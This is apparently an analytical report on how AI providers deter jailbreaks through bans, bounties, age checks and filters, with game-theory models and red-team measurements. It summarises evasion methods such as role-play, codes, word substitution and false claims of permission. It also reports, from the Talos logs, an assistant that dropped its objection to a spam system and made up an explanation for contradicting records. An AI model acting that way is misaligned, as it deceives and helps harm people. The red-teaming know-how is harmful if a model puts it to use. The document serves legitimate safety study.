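People who are working on a jailbreak usually try many times, a pattern that a filter misses if it judges each conversation separately. Suppose the bookshop's filter catches only half of the conversations in which a customer tries to extract an ending, and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The shop looks into any account that collects three flags in a month. A customer who makes ten attempts in that month has about a 95% chance of reaching three flags, compared with about 0.3% for an innocent customer who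 has 30 conversations.

Those odds assume that false alarms fall on customers at random, which they don't. If the filter wrongly flags one innocent role-play in ten, a customer who role-plays every evening has a 59% chance of reaching three flags in a month. The rule would catch most of the shop's innocent nightly role-players along with the evaders.

Someone therefore has to review the flagged conversations before the provider bans anybody. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit discussed below, describes how the company does this on its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. Software tracks how often a customer's prompts trigger the filters and how serious the content is. Authorised employees may then read the flagged material. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft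 may suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues.

Monitoring reduces privacy for all users. Microsoft stores all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, although its reviewers can open only the flagged ones. It lets some approved customers with sensitive data turn the monitoring off. AI Dungeon's players objected more to human reviewers than to the filter's mistakes, so a provider that adds human review to protect innocent role-players may upset those same players.

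A provider can also watch a suspicious account without closing it. After a public test of its filters in 2025, Anthropic suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off the filters, and updating the filters if those users had found a weakness. A ban would stop the user's attempts on that account, but the provider could no longer learn from them.

A ban hurts more when the account is worth more to its owner. Someone who has spent months building characters may lose all of them, while a jailbreaker with a new free account loses almost nothing. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Buyers wanted these accounts for spam and fraud rather than for chatbots, but such a large supply suggests that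 a banned chatbot user could replace an account cheaply.

Bans can also send customers to competitors. In 2024, Chub AI's homepage displayed "Banned from OpenAI?" and offered uncensored alternatives from $5 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Anthropic's count of 1.1 million bans in half a year therefore doesn't measure how many people stopped.

### When the account belongs to someone else

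Account penalties fail when the evader uses a stolen account. Businesses connect their software to a rented model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and a ban penalizes the owner.

In 2024 the security company Permiso leaked one of its own Amazon cloud keys as bait. Krebs on Security reports that a service selling sexual role-play was using it within minutes. The service relied on common jailbreaks and made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Permiso's Ian Ahl said that much of the role-play was harmless, though some concerned rape and the sexual abuse of children.

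Most of Permiso's $3,500 bill came from those requests, which works out at nearly five cents each. A subscriber who sent 100 messages in an evening would have cost the service almost $5, about what Chub AI charged for a month. A business with such prices could hardly afford to pay for the model it was using. (Permiso suspected a link with Chub because its characters' names matched. Chub denied any involvement and said it ran its own models.)

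Better protection of keys therefore makes the business model harder to sustain, whatever wording the jailbreaks use. By Permiso's account in The Stack, Amazon took 42 days from the first malicious use to block the misuse, and about 35 hours from when requests rose into the thousands. Amazon said it had detected the exposed key automatically and that Permiso had chosen not to act on the warning. Amazon has since added its AI service to the services it restricts when a key leaks. Ahl also found that some thieves avoided keys whose owners recorded prompts, so logging prompts can deter theft as well as reveal it.

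### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a larger group of this kind, which it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 it discovered that people were using keys stolen from its customers to generate forbidden images. In December it filed suit against ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, which allowed it to seize a website central to the scheme. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published in February 2025, named four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

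According to Microsoft, some members of the group wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users made the images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The case concerns images, not role-play, but the group also had to get past content filters. Its software reported when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which the company alleges helped members work out how to evade it. Three of the seven users in the complaint did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, and may only have wanted free access.

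Microsoft's complaint relies on laws against hacking, racketeering and trademark abuse, and on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Microsoft argues that the defendants used stolen keys to get past such a lock, and that they also circumvented its content filters. If a court accepted the argument about filters by itself, the ruling could affect ordinary jailbreakers. But nearly everything in the case stems from stolen access, so it would be a poor guide to what happens to a customer who uses a persona on their own paid account.

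The seizure clearly alarmed the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft regards this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. It is good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted one network, but little evidence that it deterred anyone else. In 2026 Help Net Security was still reporting on hackers who used stolen AI keys.

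The case has no recorded outcome beyond the court orders and seizures. Microsoft's list of its cases, which runs to June 2026, shows no judgment or arrests, although it mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other cases. Law360's listing for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows no judgment either. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators. It had already dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution.

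### Terms that forbid jailbreaking

Contract terms are a much cheaper legal measure. Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations". OpenAI's policies and the terms X announced in December 2025 contain similar bans.

These terms make it easier to close an account, because the provider doesn't have to show that the content was harmful. They probably deter few people. People who used DAN already knew that OpenAI was trying to stop them, and many enjoyed it for that reason. Even Microsoft's claims against Storm-2139 don't include breach of contract, which would have been awkward to allege against people using other customers' accounts.

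The terms can also discourage people whom providers would like to hear from. A researcher who tests a chatbot without permission may lose their account for finding a flaw. Bug bounties solve this for the people they admit by giving them permission to test and a chance of payment.

### Paying for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions past the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Participants apply to join, receive free access to the protected model and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

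OpenAI has raised its rewards for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It announced no winners or other results. The increase could mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that too few people were reporting them.

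From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get past the chemical weapons filters on a version of Claude. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The most successful strategies included role-play, codes, and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

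Anthropic paid four of the 339 participants a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. The rest received nothing. Anthropic didn't announce any prize money until the third day, so people had started for other reasons, such as curiosity and recognition. Money may affect what people do with a jailbreak more than whether they look for one.

The challenge made success easier than it would be in ordinary use. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. A provider can also hold a bounty before release and fix weaknesses before ordinary users can exploit them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one such bounty, in which researchers attacked filters the company had not yet deployed.

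Bounties could, in theory, lead members of private groups to reveal their methods. In the earlier example, a group of 30 kept its secret for most of a year on average. If a $35,000 bounty made each member ten times as likely to reveal it on any day, the average would fall to 34 days. Paying only the first person to report a jailbreak, as OpenAI did under its earlier terms, gives members another reason to report it before someone else in the group does.

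The available evidence shows that bounties attract skilled people, but not that they draw out a group's methods. Valen Tagliabue, the HackAPrompt winner, was the first to pass all eight levels of the February challenge. Pliny the Liberator also took part. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* summarises an interview in which he says he encountered a fault in the challenge's interface and then urged Anthropic to release the data it had collected. He and a colleague also describe the BASI Discord server as a grassroots community that studies attacks on AI.

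People who value sharing jailbreaks have a reason to stay out of Anthropic's bounty programme, because participants may not publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, concludes that current AI bounties have significant limitations, and notes that Anthropic's has been open only to invited researchers. Anthropic wants its programme to become the central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, which would help even if private groups never cooperated.

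The larger gap is that these bounty programmes pay nothing for a persona that gets a chatbot to write explicit romance or help with fraud. When Pliny claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, his examples concerned cybersecurity and chemistry, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Anthropic's standing bounty covers only biology. Most role-play evasions therefore earn no official reward, so their inventors have little to lose by sharing them.

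### Permitting what adults want

A provider can make some evasion unnecessary by relaxing a rule. If adults are allowed to write love scenes, they don't need a jailbreak to do it. AI Dungeon's settlement in 2021 is the closest thing to evidence that this works. Relaxing a rule does less to stop the many people who jailbreak out of curiosity or for fun. Some might lose interest in that rule once it was gone, but they could move on to another.

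OpenAI planned to try this on a far larger scale. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The original date was December (Shrivastava, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*). Under a later plan, the setting would be off by default, would probably be limited to paying users, and would depend on reliable age checks (Divya, 2025, *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*).

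OpenAI has not launched its adult mode for ChatGPT. In March 2026, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was postponing the mode to work on higher priorities but still believed in "treating adults like adults" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). OpenAI then put it on indefinite hold. In September, the mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions on erotica still applied (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). So there is no before-and-after comparison to show how many people would have stopped evading the filters.

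Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that OpenAI's vice president of product policy at the time spoke out against the plan and that investors were also worried. They had a recent example in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After xAI loosened Grok's rules on sexual content, users flooded X with sexualised pictures of real people, including minors. Allowing adult material had not satisfied users who wanted pictures of people who hadn't consented to them.

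Thubron also points to lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides. Those cases are a reason for caution about romantic role-play in particular, because a chatbot that plays a lover may deepen the attachment of someone who is already isolated. Adults face that risk too. But a ban may send the same person to a service with fewer protections.

Permission also makes the filter's flags less reliable. Suppose the bookshop lets anyone who has bought a novel discuss its ending, and this removes 4,000 of the 5,000 evasive conversations in a million. With the filter from the earlier example, at its 1% false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct falls from 32% to about 9%, because most of the real cases disappear while the false alarms remain. The shop is still better off because it has far less evasion to deal with, but a larger share of its staff's reviews will be pointless.

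A narrower rule can also be harder to enforce. A filter that blocks every sexual scene only has to recognise sex, while one that permits scenes between consenting adults also has to assess the characters' ages and consent, which fiction often leaves unstated.

### Checking ages

The bookshop's purchase records would show who had paid for a novel, but not who was typing. Age checks can't show that either, and they can also misjudge the account owner's age. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages worldwide in January 2026. Divya describes a system that infers age from patterns of behaviour, and says outside companies may check users' identities in some regions. Tom's Guide reported complaints from adults whom the system had classified as teenagers.

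If the system mistook 1% of adults for teenagers, a million out of every 100 million would get the teenagers' version. They would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions, and some would presumably look for a way round them. Proving their age may mean giving a company an identity document that connects their real name to an interest in erotica, and even people who wouldn't mind showing a card in a shop may reasonably object to that. Teenagers mistaken for adults would get access without having to evade anything.

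In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for younger users. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it applies to everyone the company detects as under 18 and avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Tangermann (2026) judged in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* that it was unlikely to improve matters much, but impressions from its first days don't show how well it works after months of changes.

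In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours that would shrink until then. It offered teenagers other features instead, such as guided interactive stories, and said it would check ages by combining its own age model with outside verification services. A guided story leaves much less room for role-play evasion than open-ended chat because the user has fewer chances to redirect it. But a teenager who wants open-ended chat can still give a false age or try another platform.

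California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a lower minimum for companion chatbots. Companies must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

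SB 243 doesn't require companies to verify everyone's age or ban role-play. Its duties towards minors depend on what the company knows, which may give a company a reason not to look too closely. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so the bookshop could probably ignore it. A company that lets a known minor reach explicit material now risks a lawsuit, but the law adds no risk for the teenager who gets round the safeguard.

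### Users who keep trying

Age checks don't affect an adult who wants help with fraud and is willing to spend weeks getting it, and no sensible provider will permit the request. A bounty helps only if someone else finds and reports the same method, and if the provider pays for that kind of method. A ban costs this person the price of another account. A lawsuit might end the attempts, but the provider must first identify the person and then persuade a court in the right country to act.

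Linking attempts is more useful because it detects persistence. The fraudster can spread the attempts over several accounts, but then has to keep the provider from connecting them through payment details or similar wording. Each extra account slows the work and adds another chance of a mistake. Linking no longer works if the fraudster switches to an open model on a private computer, because the provider then has no account to close or conversations to link.

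## Which side is gaining?

OpenAI's November 2023 update disabled most of the jailbreaks then in circulation but barely increased the effort needed to evade the filters. Whether providers or users are gaining therefore depends on whether one counts working jailbreaks or measures that effort.

### Four measures of advantage

Providers gain when evasion takes more effort, when methods stop working sooner, when fewer people can use them, or when their output does less harm. One of these measures can improve while another worsens. A stricter filter might increase the time needed to evade it from five minutes to a week, but the few people who still succeed could keep their method for longer because the provider has less misuse to notice. Without agreed measures, both sides can claim to be ahead, as Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic did over Fable 5.

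Harm is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyberattacks compares a jailbreak's output with what an attacker could get elsewhere at the time. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, would be serious if no other tool could find the flaw yet. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

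By this standard, the method that led the American government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 was minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible. It is less useful for fiction, because a forbidden scene may do harm through what it depicts or who reads it, even if it gives nobody a new ability.

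### What each side has in its favour

Users can study a filter after the provider has released it, and they need only one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who succeeds can share the method with thousands of others.

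Providers see every message, can update the filter for everyone at once, and can close accounts. Suppose the bookshop has a 2% chance of closing a customer's account after each failed attempt. A customer whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success would then have only about a one-in-three chance of getting the ending before losing the account. The filter is no better, but the customer can no longer make unlimited attempts unless new accounts are easy to get.

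### A game in which the provider moves first

A two-player game can model the contest. The bookshop chooses a filter, and a customer who knows how good it is decides whether to try to get past it. The customer gains 10 points for getting an ending and loses 1 point in time and trouble for each attempt. The shop loses 12 points for each leaked ending. It also loses 1 point for using a loose filter, 4 for a strict one, and 15 for one that blocks anything remotely doubtful, mainly because filtering interrupts innocent customers.

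| Filter | Attempts that succeed | Average cost of getting the ending | Customer's payoff from trying | Customer's choice | Shop's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 2 | 8 | Tries | −13 |
| Strict | 5% | 20 | −10 | Doesn't try | −4 |
| Blocks anything doubtful | 0% | No number of attempts is enough | Loses 1 point per attempt | Doesn't try | −15 |

The shop should predict the customer's response to each filter and choose the strict one. That filter would miss one attempt in 20, but the customer doesn't make the attempt. Trying is worthwhile only if

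p × V > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of the ending and c is the cost of an attempt. With these numbers, the customer gives up once p falls below 10%. The shop could also keep the loose filter and make each attempt cost more than 5 points, for example by threatening an account that the customer values.

However, a customer who values success at 50 points would keep trying against the strict filter, and people who evade filters for fun may find it a better puzzle.

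If one customer posts a wording that works, trying it becomes worthwhile for the others. Suppose a share f of customers copy it before the shop blocks it. The shop's average payoff per customer is then −4 − 12f, which is better than the loose filter's −13 only while f is below three quarters. A strict filter that the shop repairs too slowly can therefore be worse than a loose one, because it produces false alarms and the endings leak anyway.

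The two leading American providers describe similar aims. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and wants successful ones to be hard to produce. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist, and wants finding them to take considerable time and effort.

### How much effort experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests providers' safeguards with their cooperation, has measured that effort directly by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Xander Davies gives approximate times for two further comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work.

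| What the experts compared | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier and a later system, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different providers, all on biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row is the best evidence that providers were gaining, since the effort rose about fortyfold in half a year. But part of that increase is because the experts broke the earlier system with a method that was already public and had to invent one for the later system. Davies calls attack time a rough metric. The times are also for specialists, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

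Also, only the discoverer has to spend the seven hours. Spread over 1,000 people who copy the method, that time comes to about 25 seconds each. The extra effort protects a provider best when the discoverer reports the method privately, as the institute does.

Greater model capability accounts for only part of this improvement. In a public contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes most of the progress to money and work spent on defences. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then.

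Testers had less success with some models in 2026. Anthropic reported in June that its own teams, the American government, the UK institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. According to SC Media, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced only two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific, fairly simple task.

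These totals aren't directly comparable with the institute's seven hours, because they add up the work of many people, some of them presumably much less skilled. But if Fable 5 had been as easy to break as the system that took seven hours, one of those testers would probably have succeeded.

OpenAI now searches for jailbreaks mostly by machine. For GPT-5.6, it searched for universal jailbreaks using computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, an Nvidia AI chip. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing software attacks, and the company added defences against them. Its searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards'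 internal rules, which ordinary users can't.

In one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of prompts. According to the system card, OpenAI had attacking programs write the fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. Astra also improved against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation, including some that OpenAI had not used in training.

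### Attackers who adapt

Research on adaptive attackers, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), has found that published defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attacks designed to beat them. A defence can still make such attacks require more computing. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) studied a detector that was reported to let no attacks through in some settings. Their adapted attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against a small open model. They then built a replacement detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

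In the bookshop game, the replacement would both lower p and raise c. But Derya and Sunar tested their own defence, and another attacker may find a weakness they missed.

Tests of newer commercial models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model. Users who copy old personas from forums are therefore much less likely to succeed than in 2023, though the decline has been smaller for persistent and inventive users.

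### What attackers' own logs contain

Criminals may not need to be inventive. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people using AI for hacking and other abuse. The logs came from computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed the logs by accident.

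Talos found only unsophisticated disguises. People usually claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Claims to own the equipment involved were also common. Some people described the work as a security exercise or divided it into harmless-looking pieces, and a few tried personas or approval given in advance.

An assistant helping to build a bulk email system objected that the messages would mislead people who had never signed up for the service. When the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former members, the assistant withdrew its objection and made up an explanation for records that contradicted the claim. Another model increasingly resisted helping someone build a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but it had already written the basic tool.

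The logs are an uneven sample, because careful attackers are less likely to leave theirs exposed. They can't show how often personas work in ordinary chat, because they come from coding tools and because a false claim of permission misleads the model about the user without changing the character it plays, as role-play does. They do show that plain lies can be enough for a serious purpose, and people with an easy method that works have little reason to learn a difficult one.

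This is compatible with the hours the institute's experts spent, because they were looking for a reusable way to get one of the most heavily defended kinds of request past the safeguards. The people in the logs often needed only the next piece of code, which might have looked much the same if a legitimate security tester had asked for it.

Providers can check whether users have the permission they claim. OpenAI offers vetted security workers a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. That version completed 92% of tasks that involve writing a demonstration attack, compared with 2.4% for the standard version. Users who claim permission without proof should therefore get less help from Astra than from the models in the logs, though Talos could not test this because it published its findings before Astra's release.

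### Weapons, software and love stories

The institute's times vary as much by subject as by model generation, largely because providers have concentrated their spending on a few subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where the public version has additional safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests another reason for the gap. A subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. Even in biology, though, stronger protection blocks more harmless requests. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

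Checking a user's credentials also helps less with fiction, where permitted and forbidden scenes look much alike. A provider can confirm that someone works in security, but a novelist and someone pretending to write a novel may ask for the same scene.

The institute didn't publish a separate time for fiction. The nearest figure, ten minutes for "other harmful categories", suggests that an expert would have had little trouble. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI trained the model to avoid romantic role-play with anyone known or predicted to be under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for that age group, including sexual content. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the scores don't show how often a teenager would get a forbidden scene in practice.

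Providers have clearly gained ground on weapons and, more recently, on cyberattacks, at least in tests. For adult fiction, there is good evidence that the simplest pretexts no longer work on leading chatbots, but hardly any evidence that a determined user now needs much longer to get around the filters.

### Leaving for an open model

Users who download an open model don't need role-play to evade its restrictions, because they can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any accompanying filter. The developer can't repair that copy because it doesn't run on the developer's computers.

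Suppose the bookshop's customer could instead download a model that has learned the novel's plot, and that using it is worth 3 points to the customer after the trouble of setting it up. While the shop has a loose filter, the customer prefers its chatbot, which is worth 8. With the strict filter, the download becomes the better choice. The shop has then stopped the evasion completely, but the customer still learns who the murderer is from the downloaded model.

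How much this matters depends on the content. If the customer only wanted a love scene between adults, the provider keeps its service as it wishes and the customer finds a more suitable one. If the customer wanted help with weapons or cyberattacks, the provider has only delayed them. The institute cites outside estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong defences on the leading models are still worthwhile, because governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

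The logs show people using both uncensored and closed models. Talos saw one person abandon a model that refused a task and use an uncensored one to complete it. But Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, even though discussion on underground forums has been turning to open ones. Presumably the closed models were more capable or convenient, which outweighed the trouble their safeguards caused. A delay of some months probably matters less to someone writing a romance, since older models could already write one.

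### Arms race or settlement?

The term "arms race" fits the contest over weapons and cyberattacks fairly well. Davies says the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress, and expects attacks by determined adversaries to keep growing more complex. But many of the participants are professional testers invited by the providers. They report what they find, so each success tends to strengthen the defence.

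Most users seem to drop out of the contest early. Most accounts in the 2023 collection shared only one jailbreak. People who want a scene that a chatbot refuses can reword the request, accept a milder version or go to a more permissive platform, all without a new method. Providers also stop before their filters are complete. The institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak, even on subjects that their makers had tried to restrict.

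This is the outcome to expect from the bookshop game. A customer stops when another attempt is likely to take more effort than the result is worth, and the shop stops tightening its filter when the extra false alarms would do more harm than the leaks they would prevent. Some evasion continues, but neither side finds it worthwhile to try much harder. The evidence for such a balance is indirect, because a person who gives up leaves no jailbreak for researchers to collect.

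Attacks that take less effort could upset this balance. The 2026 tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used an openly available toolkit in which one model attacks another, so a search that once took an expert's time can increasingly run unattended. If the effort per attempt falls from 1 point to a tenth of a point, the bookshop's strict filter no longer deters the ordinary customer. But an automated search may also send the provider thousands of failed attempts, a pattern that account monitoring is well suited to detect.
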